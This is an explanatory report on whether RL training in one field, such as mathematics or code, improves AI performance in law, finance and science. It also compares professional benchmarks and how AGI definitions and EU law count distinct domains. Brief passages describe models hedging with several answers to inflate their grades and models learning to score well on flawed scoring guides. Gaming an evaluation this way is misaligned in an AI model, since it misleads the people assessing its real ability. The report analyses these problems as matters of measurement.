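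Liu and colleagues found that agents kept more of their other abilities after training in simulations that present a lot of information at each step and need long plans. Four simulations are too few to establish this, and the researchers call their evidence indicative. They therefore also tried adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes, while leaving the task unchanged. An agent trained this way in WebShop, a shopping simulation, completed 25.8% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, up from 21.9% before training. Without the added details, the same training lowered its score to 17.0%.

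### The same training in different models

If the distance between two fields belonged to the fields alone, the same training should have roughly the same effect on any model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both improved in mathematics overall. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of those changes were tiny, but on six of the eight tests both models moved by more than two points. Five of them are:

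| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |

None of the 14 tests covers law or finance. The two models also differ in several ways at once, which complicates the comparison. They come from different developers, and only Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. They ended with about the same score on the planning test, so Qwen may have been learning something that Gemma had already learned in its earlier training.

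Li, Pan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with its instruction-following version, which has the same developer and size and differs only in that earlier training. Training on programming raised the instruction-following version's MATH500 score by 3.0 points and training on mathematics raised it by 3.6, a ratio of 0.83. For the base model, programming lowered the score by 5.6 points and mathematics raised it by 19.6, a ratio of −0.29. The base model's outputs suggest that training on code made its answer format rigid, so the scoring program often couldn't find the answer to a mathematics problem. Part of the negative ratio may therefore reflect format rather than mathematical ability.

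Liu and colleagues' agents show the same dependence on earlier training. Before RL in the shopping simulation, one version of Llama had been trained only on shopping, and another on examples of shopping, household and laboratory tasks. The RL left the first version's Sokoban score almost unchanged (12.5% to 12.8%) but lowered the second's from 14.1% to 9.0%. In another example, from finance, the mathematics training that lowered the FinBench score of Hu and colleagues' Qwen-based model by 7.3 points raised a small Llama model's score by 1.5 points.

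The training method matters too. Besides RL, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 75.5% to about 87% with either method. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 29.4% to 35.3% with RL and fell to 18.8% with fine-tuning. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 non-mathematics tests after fine-tuning. Some scores fell to exactly zero, so again the models may have given answers in a form that could not be scored.

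### Why the starting model matters

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of how this happens. In their account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely. For a single training problem $x$, the chance of choosing strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ changes like this:

$$p_{\text{after}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; p_{\text{before}}(z \mid x') \left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}.$$

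The sign $\propto$ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent $c$ measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation.

Suppose a model has two strategies, calculating and looking for a rule. Training on a mathematics problem raises its chance of calculating from 25% to 50%, which multiplies the weight on calculating by 2 and the weight on looking for a rule by 2/3. Before this training, the model calculated 20% of the time on a tax question. If the training carries over fully ($c$ = 1), the weights on that question become 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 and 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53, so after rescaling the model calculates 43% of the time. This helps if the question needs a calculation and hurts if it needs a rule. If the model represents the two problems as unrelated, $c$ is 0 and it still calculates 20% of the time on the tax question.

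Both the exponent and the initial preferences depend on the model, so under the theory, training on the same mathematics problems could make one model better at tax and another worse. The proof relies on a much simplified account of learning. Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after it, which is some direct evidence that strategies shift. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did not do this analysis for Gemma, so they haven't shown that strategies explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

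A statement such as "programming is far from law" is therefore incomplete as a claim about transfer unless it specifies the model and the training method. A result from a 2025 model may not hold for its successor, even if the work of programmers and lawyers hasn't changed. Some patterns do recur across models. In the six-field study, the pattern of transfer between fields was much the same in the small and large models, although the large one also improved slightly on tables after training in other fields. The distance between two fields may therefore depend partly on the fields themselves, but an experiment on one model can't show how much.

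### What outsiders don't know about training

Transfer claims about commercial systems are hard to test, mainly because nobody outside the laboratory knows what the systems were trained on. If a model with extra programming practice is good at contracts, its developer may also have trained it on contracts. Outsiders usually can't get the version from before the training either, so they have no earlier score to compare with.

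Researchers therefore study the models available to them. Hu and colleagues began with 466 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and confirmed that 31 had undergone reinforcement learning (RL) of the relevant kind. They chose 12 that were small, could already follow instructions and had disclosed RL data, then added six others for a total of 18. These models may not resemble the leading commercial systems, which are far larger and are trained on far more data.

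Even a full list of RL problems leaves out the first stage of training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found questions on which a weaker model gave the data set's answer more often than a stronger model did. They suspect that those answers are wrong and that the weaker model had memorised them. They also cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. A higher mathematics score after training on programming may therefore not be due to the programming. An experiment could check this by training another copy of the model on the same programs with random rewards.

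### Training bought field by field

Many AI developers pay outside companies for RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of scoring them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from November 2026, names Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers and lists coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology among the fields. For example, a seller might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the criteria for a good set of slides. ChinaTalk describes such training as often specific to one domain, which is why developers buy so many environments.

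WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, summarising a December 2026 report in *The Atlantic*, says that companies hire former lawyers and investment bankers to recreate their work. One simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility includes more than 100 invented documents. Developers also want real documents. The Swedish business site Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* reports that material from law and accounting is in particular demand. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία* relays a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload work from their past and present jobs. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated environments.

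Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises data sets that each target a measured weakness in current models. Two of them are called "Terminal Bench" and "Tau 3", names very close to those of two benchmarks in Zhu's study of economic tasks. Scale AI says it keeps its training data separate from benchmark test sets, so a customer's model need not have trained on the test questions, but it would still have trained on the same kind of task.

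If a developer buys training environments in software, law and finance, and its model then passes a good test in each, the claim that the model is competent in all three fields is true. But the scores give little support to the claim that training in one field improved another, because they would look the same whether or not the software training had also improved the model's legal work.

The purchases show only that developers don't expect transfer to replace direct training entirely. Transfer could still be strong. If direct training on law would add 20 points and the transfer ratio from programming were 0.6, training on programming would add 12 points in law, and the other 8 could still be worth the lawyers' fees.

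Training an AI system in one field may also improve it in others. The best recent evidence comes from Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on medical tasks, using a language model to write each task and its scoring guide. Before training on a task, their system wrote a deliberately useless answer designed to score well, and revised the guide if the answer succeeded. After training, the model gained 6.6 points on PRBench Hard, a set of 550 expert-written legal and financial tasks, with gains of 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. It also gained 8.0 points on ProfBench, which has reports in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting.

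Without the checks on the scoring guides, medical training raised scores by only 1.2 points on PRBench Hard and 4.7 on ProfBench. Good scoring seems to have mattered a lot for transfer, perhaps because a model that learns to score well on a bad guide learns nothing useful in other fields. Hu and colleagues' discouraging results for law and finance may not apply to training of this kind, because they came from much smaller models trained on questions with one correct answer.

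The medical, legal and financial tests all asked for long answers and scored them against a list of criteria, so the model may have learned more about writing thorough reports than about legal reasoning. That would still be transfer, and it would be useful to a law firm. Dai and colleagues did not report results for a copy of the model trained on law or finance, so we can't tell whether the 5.6-point gain is most of what legal training would have achieved or a small part.

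A developer that buys environments in many fields might get better generalisation than one that buys them in a single field. In the six-field study, copies trained on a mixture of all six did about as well in each field as copies trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. But every tested field was in the mixture, so this comparison didn't test transfer to an untrained field. A developer with environments in twenty professions could test that by training one copy on all twenty and another on all but law. If the second copy gained nearly as much in law as the first, the developer would have evidence for a transfer claim as well as a coverage claim. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the starting model nor the environments.

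## How do AI systems perform in each profession, and does writing code explain it?

Outsiders can test a finished model on professional work, even though they can't rerun its training. On a test that applies the same rules to three professions, one leading model completes 71% of the tasks in corporate law, 69% in investment banking and 80% in management consulting. Its scores vary much more within software and within science. Its coding skill probably explains part of its success in finance and science, but those tasks also require working out what to calculate.

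### One model across the professions

Many of the newest scores come from Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers and also runs tests. For its APEX-Agents test, investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks for an agent to carry out in a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat. The current version, described in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 80 tasks for each profession. A language model checks the agent's work on each task against a list of yes-or-no criteria, four on average.

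The table shows scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The scores for law, banking and consulting come from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* and *Best AI models for management consulting agents*. The other scores come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and most of the grading rules come from Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

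| Field | Test | Source of the tasks | What earns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | issues reported in public Python projects | passing every automatic test | 98.2% |
| Software | APEX-SWE | Mercor and the company Cognition | passing tests and meeting experts' criteria | 67.6% |
| Software | FrontierCode | people who maintain open-source projects | a change good enough to merge | 54.6% |
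| Software | ProgramBench | Meta | a rebuilt program that behaves like the original | 20.0% |
| Law | APEX-Agents | corporate lawyers | meeting every criterion | 71.2% |
| Finance | APEX-Agents | investment bankers | meeting every criterion | 69.3% |
| Consulting | APEX-Agents | management consultants | meeting every criterion | 80.0% |
| Science | SUPERChem | chemistry experts | the right multiple-choice answer | 79.6% |
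| Science | SciCode | real laboratory problems | code that passes tests, part by part | 57.4% |
| Science | GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | every value within a set tolerance | 30.0% |
| 44 occupations | GDPval | experienced professionals | a language model's marks | 88.3% |

Each profession has only 80 tasks, so the two-point difference between law and banking is too small to be meaningful, and even the larger gap between those two and consulting could be partly luck. The best and worst software scores differ by 78 points. Both tests use the same agent software and automatic checks, so this gap comes mainly from differences between the tasks. Fixing one fault in an existing program is evidently much easier than rebuilding a whole program from its documentation.

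Other models are less even across the professions. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra leads in law with 88.9% and scores 75.2% in consulting. It doesn't appear in Mercor's top ten for banking, where tenth place has 61.5%, so it probably scored at least 27 points lower there than in law, though the list could also have omitted it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash leads in banking but comes sixth in law.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers more professions than the other tests, but it gives a single score for all of them. Its tasks come from the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives an early breakdown by profession. Models did best on well-defined projects where all the background fits in a prompt, which included much of the work of software developers, editors and government grant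 managers. Those occupations share little subject matter, so the form of the work may have mattered more than the field.

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly. *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper that introduced the test in January, reported a top score of 24.0%. By November, Mercor reported 84.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Mercor revised the tasks in September to make sure each has one right answer that an agent can find. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision raised scores overall.

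Developers may also have trained their models on similar work, since Mercor offers them more than 50,000 expert-written tasks in over 30 fields. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

### Why equal percentages don't mean equal competence

The choice of scoring rule can create or remove a gap between two fields. Mercor publishes two scores for each profession: the share of tasks completed in full, $p$, and a mean score with partial credit for each criterion met, $m$. Together they give the average credit on the tasks that the agent failed:

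$$\text{credit on failed tasks} = \frac{m - p}{1 - p}.$$

For Opus 5.5, the results are:

| Profession | Tasks completed in full | Score with partial credit | Credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 71.2% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Banking | 69.3% | 73.7% | 14% |
| Consulting | 80.0% | 84.7% | 24% |

Law and banking scores are two points apart when only fully completed tasks count, but 12 points apart with partial credit, because a failed legal task usually contains much correct work and a failed banking task contains little. One possible reason is that banking criteria often depend on one another. In Mercor's sample task, the agent edits a financial model of a merger and reports eight percentages, so one wrong assumption near the start could make all eight wrong. Banking may also have more tasks with a single criterion, which rules out partial credit.

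The number of criteria matters even more. Harvey, the legal AI company, released a test called LAB in May 2026. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers broke real client matters into 1,749 tasks of the kind a partner gives an associate, and wrote more than 100,000 criteria for them, or about 57 per task. An agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains why: a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because the ninth could ruin the deal.

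Mercor reports that Gemini 4 Argon passes 27.4% of the LAB tasks, the best score of any model, and 82.4% of the tasks on APEX-Agents. This gap does not by itself show that the model is poor at law and good at everything else in APEX-Agents, because LAB tasks have more criteria, which could account for the whole difference. A model that meets each criterion 97.75% of the time, independently of the others, would pass $0.9775^{57}$, or 27%, of tasks with 57 criteria, and $0.9775^{4}$, or 91%, of tasks with four. In practice, failures tend to occur together, so the true rate for each criterion is probably lower than 97.75%, and the LAB tasks may also be harder in other ways.

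LAB's tasks are also public, so a developer could train a model on them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a version that uses 120 private tasks to avoid this problem.

Percentages reported under the same test name can mean different things. In GDPval's original grading, according to Epoch AI, an expert ranks unlabeled work from a model and a professional, so a score of 50% could mean that the model did as well as the professionals. Mercor instead has a language model grade the work and reports an average mark, so Opus 5.5's score of 88.3% does not mean that it beats professionals 88% of the time.

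New tasks of the same type can also produce very different scores. Mercor had experts write 132 more tasks for GDPval, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 83.5% on the original tasks and 47.5% on 99 new ones. The new tasks may be harder, or the developers may have trained their models on tasks much like the old ones. Either way, the software score is higher than the 71.2% in law if we use the original tasks, and lower if we use the new ones.

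Names of fields can also be misleading. Mercor files τ³-Banking under banking, but the benchmark's tasks are in customer service and have little to do with valuing companies. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, which 175 bankers helped develop, has tasks much closer to investment bankers' work. Agents have to produce financial models, slides and reports that can take a banker eight hours. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 33.8% of the time, but newer models have since replaced it.

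### Measuring fields by the length of a task

Because percentages depend so much on the test, METR tried to compare fields in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. If $h$ is the horizon and $t$ is the time a task takes a person, METR's formula for the chance of success, leaving out a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, is

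$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. With that slope, a model with a 100-minute horizon completes 50% of 100-minute tasks, 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this formula to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for self-driving cars:

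| Field | Horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

The levels differed enormously, but most of the growth rates were similar. If horizons double every four months, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter than another's is a little over two years behind it. A large gap in level may therefore be better evidence of when a field will catch up than of how different its work is. Such a gap can also come from a single weak skill. On one of the computer-use tests, 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

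These estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score and had to assume $\beta$ was 0.6, and many of the human times were estimates. None of the nine benchmarks covered legal or financial work. The method also fails where longer tasks aren't harder for models, as METR found with questions about videos. The choice of field also matters a lot. Epoch AI notes that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

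METR (2026) repeated in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. No newer study seems to compare as many fields in this way.

METR still publishes horizons for new models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, mainly using tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do all the intellectual work a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human times are also closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks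 of that length.

Even within METR's own tasks, a model's success is uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another of the same length in the same broad field.

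### Is scientific research one domain?

Scores within science differ about as much as scores within software. Mercor reports these results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | answers graduate-level questions with four options | 96.2% |
| SUPERChem | answers advanced chemistry questions with up to 26 options | 80.3% |
| SciCode | writes code for parts of a research problem | 49.3% |
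| GeneBench-Pro | analyses messy genetic data and reports the result | 36.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on GeneBench-Pro, so the real difference between them is smaller than 60 points. GeneBench-Pro's score also rests on only ten problems, although each model tries each one ten times. But luck and guessing probably don't explain the whole difference. The chemistry test supplies the question and the possible answers, while the genetics test requires the agent to decide which data to trust and how to model them.

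Two other studies from 2026 suggest a similar division. In *TheoPhysEval* (October), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 well-defined, unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The studies covered different sciences, were three months apart, and included only two open-ended projects, so comparing them can't show how much harder open-ended research is.

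Whether science counts as one domain depends partly on the test for separateness. The same five models hold the top five places on both SUPERChem (chemistry) and GeneBench-Pro (genetics): GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0. A model's rank on one test therefore partly predicts its rank on the other, which is a reason to treat the two subjects as one domain when comparing models. (Mercor may have run the small genetics test on only a few models, which would make the overlap less impressive.) But nobody could have predicted a 36% score in genetics from an 80% score in chemistry, so the subjects look like separate domains if the test is whether one score predicts the other.

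A coverage claim depends on the level, so "scientific research" is too broad to be a single entry on the list. A developer whose model gets excellent scores on science questions has shown that the model can answer questions scientists have already formulated, which is only part of what scientists do. Splitting science into physics, chemistry and biology wouldn't solve the problem, because each field also involves more than answering such questions.

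### Finance and data analysis done by writing programs

Overlap between skill sets is hardest to judge when a system does financial modelling or data analysis by writing programs. In Mercor's sample banking task, the agent receives a spreadsheet model of a merger. The agent has to change two assumptions and work out how much each company's shareholders gain or lose at two bid prices and two levels of cash payment. One of the right answers is 36.83%, and the agent gets no credit for answering 37%.

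One view is that this is software skill applied again. A short program could open the file, change the assumptions, run through the combinations and round the results. A programmer who had never worked in a bank could write it, because the spreadsheet already contains the formulas. The agent in GeneBench-Pro likewise works in Python or R. On this view, finance and data analysis add little to a list that already includes software.

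The opposing view is that the skilled part is deciding what a program should calculate. Bennett and colleagues mention models of leveraged buyouts, which are company purchases funded mostly by debt. An analyst may have to choose between the mean and the median of a set of figures. The program runs without error either way, but the bank wants a particular one, and the reason may be in an old email. Someone also has to notice when a result is implausible.

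Models' rankings in programming only partly match their rankings in banking. Opus 5.5 is first on several software tests and second in banking. But GPT-6 Astra is among the top five on most of Mercor's software tests and missing from the top ten in banking, while Gemini 3.7 Flash leads in banking without reaching the top five on any of the software tests. This is moderate evidence against the view that programming skill is nearly all that banking tasks require. It isn't stronger because the lists are from slightly different dates and some of the margins are small.

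The pattern of failures for Opus 5.5 is compatible with both views. The model usually earns little credit on the banking tasks it fails, whereas separate programming slips would probably leave most of the eight percentages correct. Either a wrong choice at the start or an early programming error would produce such low scores.

Bennett and colleagues provide more direct evidence. All the agents in APEX-Agents can run code, yet their results depended on whether they looked for the conventions they were supposed to follow. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the office messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, searched them in only about 15%, although it was told that useful information might be there. Kimi K3's task completion rate was 29.7% higher in runs where it searched, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 24.3% higher. The agents may also have been more careful in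 other ways in those runs, so searching may explain only part of the gains.

Some models also hedged by giving several answers when the task had only one. This could raise their scores under the original grading, which required only one of the answers to be right. The new grading gives no credit for hedging, and some older models lost more than 20% as a result. These models could evidently produce the right number but could not, or at least did not, choose it over the others.

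These results support the view that choosing what to compute is separate from programming, but they do not show that it is a financial skill. Looking up an employer's conventions and committing to an answer are just as useful to lawyers and consultants, and APEX-Agents tests them in all three professions. An agent that learned to search its messages could improve in all three without learning any finance.

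Some of the necessary judgement seems to be specific to particular jobs. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built grading criteria from documents that financial professionals had written in the course of their work. It found that a well-prompted language model could produce similar criteria where the conventions were common knowledge, but not where the standards were unwritten and specific to a role. This is only indirect evidence about doing the work, because it concerns writing criteria, but a model that can't state a standard is unlikely to meet it reliably.

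An experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of code. They used RL to train versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems alone, with a tool that runs Python programs, and then tested them on questions from other fields. These are the average scores on three general tests, which include GPQA and a set of questions from many subjects called WebInstruct:

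| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no code tool | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| Original model with the code tool | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Trained on mathematics with the code tool | 53.2% | 62.0% |

Adding the tool without training made both models worse, so access to code is not enough. After training only on mathematics, both did better with the tool than they had without it. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a way of using tools that doesn't depend on the subject. If so, part of what looks like competence in several fields is one shared skill, as the first view predicts.

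However, the experiment lacks an important comparison with a model trained on the same mathematics without the tool. Training on mathematics alone sometimes improves other fields, and the scores also rose in philosophy, where few questions should need a program. Part of the improvement may come from learning to use the tool in the required format. The researchers also trained a copy of the smaller model without their prompt template, which separates thinking from tool calls. It scored 61.4% on WebInstruct, compared with 60.4% for the original model without the tool and 73.6% for the fully trained one.

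The tests also consist of questions with definite answers, where someone else has already decided what to calculate, so the tests can't measure whether learning to use code improves that decision. To find out how much of an agent's financial skill is programming, researchers would have to give it the same professional tasks with and without a code tool, which none of the professional tests above does. The closest comparison uses a set of banking questions that models answer in a single response, without working through files as an agent. Fable 5.1 scores 71.1% on those questions, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*, and 66.7% with partial credit on the APEX-Agents banking tasks, where it can run code. The tasks differ, so the lower score doesn't mean that code is no help.

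## How do published definitions of general AI decide what counts as a different domain?

Most published definitions of general AI require competence in a wide range of tasks or mental abilities, but few include a rule for deciding when two tasks or abilities count as different. European Union law also lacks such a rule, even though companies' legal duties can depend on the distinction. The clearest rule comes from researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require. These ratings help predict which questions a model will get right, but they treat law and business as a single category of knowledge.

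### Definitions that count tasks

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI, which define it in very different terms. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel refer to the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle many topics, tasks and languages, and several kinds of input and output.

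Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, because it was competent at only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs.

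Morris and colleagues criticised Legg and Goertzel's definition for leaving open which tasks and which people it refers to. Their own definition specifies which people but not which tasks, and "most" tasks has no clear meaning until someone decides how to count them. Suppose a system can review, draft and summarise contracts but can't debug programs or design websites. If these count as five tasks, it can do most of them. If contract work counts as a single task, it can do only one of three. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

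"Levels of AGI" treats physical tasks as adding to a system's generality but doesn't require them for AGI, partly because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. It does require a system to be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. The learning requirement helps in judging untested fields, because a system that can learn unfamiliar work may cope with a field that nobody thought to test.

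Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) distinguish five degrees of generality. A scale like this avoids drawing a single line between narrow and general AI, but placing a system on it still requires deciding which kinds of work count as different.

### Definitions that count mental abilities

Other definitions count abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025) take their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential account of how human abilities are organised. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as having a general factor at the top, ten broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include quantitative reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, and reading and writing.

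The theory's boundaries between abilities are based heavily on factor analysis of people's test scores. Abilities count as separate largely because people who are strong in one are not always strong in another. This is good evidence about people, but the results of factor analysis depend on who takes the tests, so models' abilities might divide differently.

The ten cognitive faculties that Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 are also abilities. Counting abilities handles the contract example better than counting tasks, because reviewing and summarising a contract require many of the same abilities, so doing both adds little more to the count than doing one. But a list of abilities doesn't mention contracts, so a lawyer has to work out what it implies for legal work.

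### The legal test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the definition doesn't explain what makes two tasks distinct. Companies that put such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

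In practice, the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission reasons that training a model with a billion parameters on a large data set typically takes this much computation, and that models with these kinds of output can do many different tasks.

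The European Commission's threshold is much easier to check than a list of tasks, but it measures generality only indirectly, so the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, for example because it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model may count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Anyone who argues for an exception therefore still has to decide which tasks are distinct. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

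### Reducing 14 abilities to four

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues proposed a way to test generality directly. The study is outside advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They started from 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues had listed in 2021 to study the effects of AI on work. The 14 include memory, planning, navigation, communication, and emotion and self-control. Burden and colleagues describe domains as abilities that some kinds of cognitive task require and others don't. To make testing easier for developers, they kept only the four that they considered most relevant:

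- attention and search, such as finding the items in a document that meet certain criteria
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They argue that a model can do many demanding tasks without acting in the physical world, which is a fair reason to drop movement. They don't give a similar argument for dropping memory, and they accept that a different choice of four could be defensible. They also point out that "tasks" could mean either these broad domains or specific types of problem, as long as the meaning of "wide range" changes to match. The number of domains therefore has no significance on its own.

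The procedure has four steps. The assessor first decides exactly what to test, including whether the model may use tools such as web search. The assessor then excludes models that can't take instructions for varied tasks. Next, the assessor gives the model questions rated from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability they demand. The model's score for the domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, the assessor combines the scores into a decision.

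One way to combine them is to take an average and compare it with a threshold. For $n$ scores $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, Burden and colleagues tried the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad G = \left(\prod_i a_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/a_i}.$$

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in how much one weak domain lowers the overall score. A hypothetical model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. With a threshold of 3.5, it would count as general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean.

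For the 15 real models in the study, the averaging rule hardly matters because each model's scores are fairly even. GPT-4o, for example, gets 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The threshold matters much more, and the results at these three thresholds are the same for every average:

| Threshold | Models that qualify | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o; the two largest LLaMA models; the three largest DeepSeek models |
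| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | o1 and o1-mini; the two largest DeepSeek models |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | o1 |

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but suggest that 4.0 matches the intuitive idea of a general-purpose model. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at that level, but its score in their own figures is 3.90, just below the threshold. A DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters qualifies with 4.13. That model is "distilled", meaning its developer trained it on the output of a much larger one.

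Few people would say that the small model is general-purpose but GPT-4o is not. One likely reason for this odd result is that the four domains don't include factual knowledge, in which small distilled models tend to be weak. Adding a knowledge domain might reverse the two models' order.

The proposal also conflicts with one of the Act's recitals, which guide how the Act is interpreted. The recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The smallest LLaMA model in the study has about a billion parameters but an average score of 1.61, so it would not count as general under any of the thresholds above.

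Another way to decide is to require a pass in a minimum number of domains. If a model has to pass in all of them, a single weakness disqualifies it, and the number of qualifying models falls quickly as the threshold rises. Burden and colleagues found that a small change in the required number can change whether several models qualify, and suggested three passes out of four as one reasonable rule.

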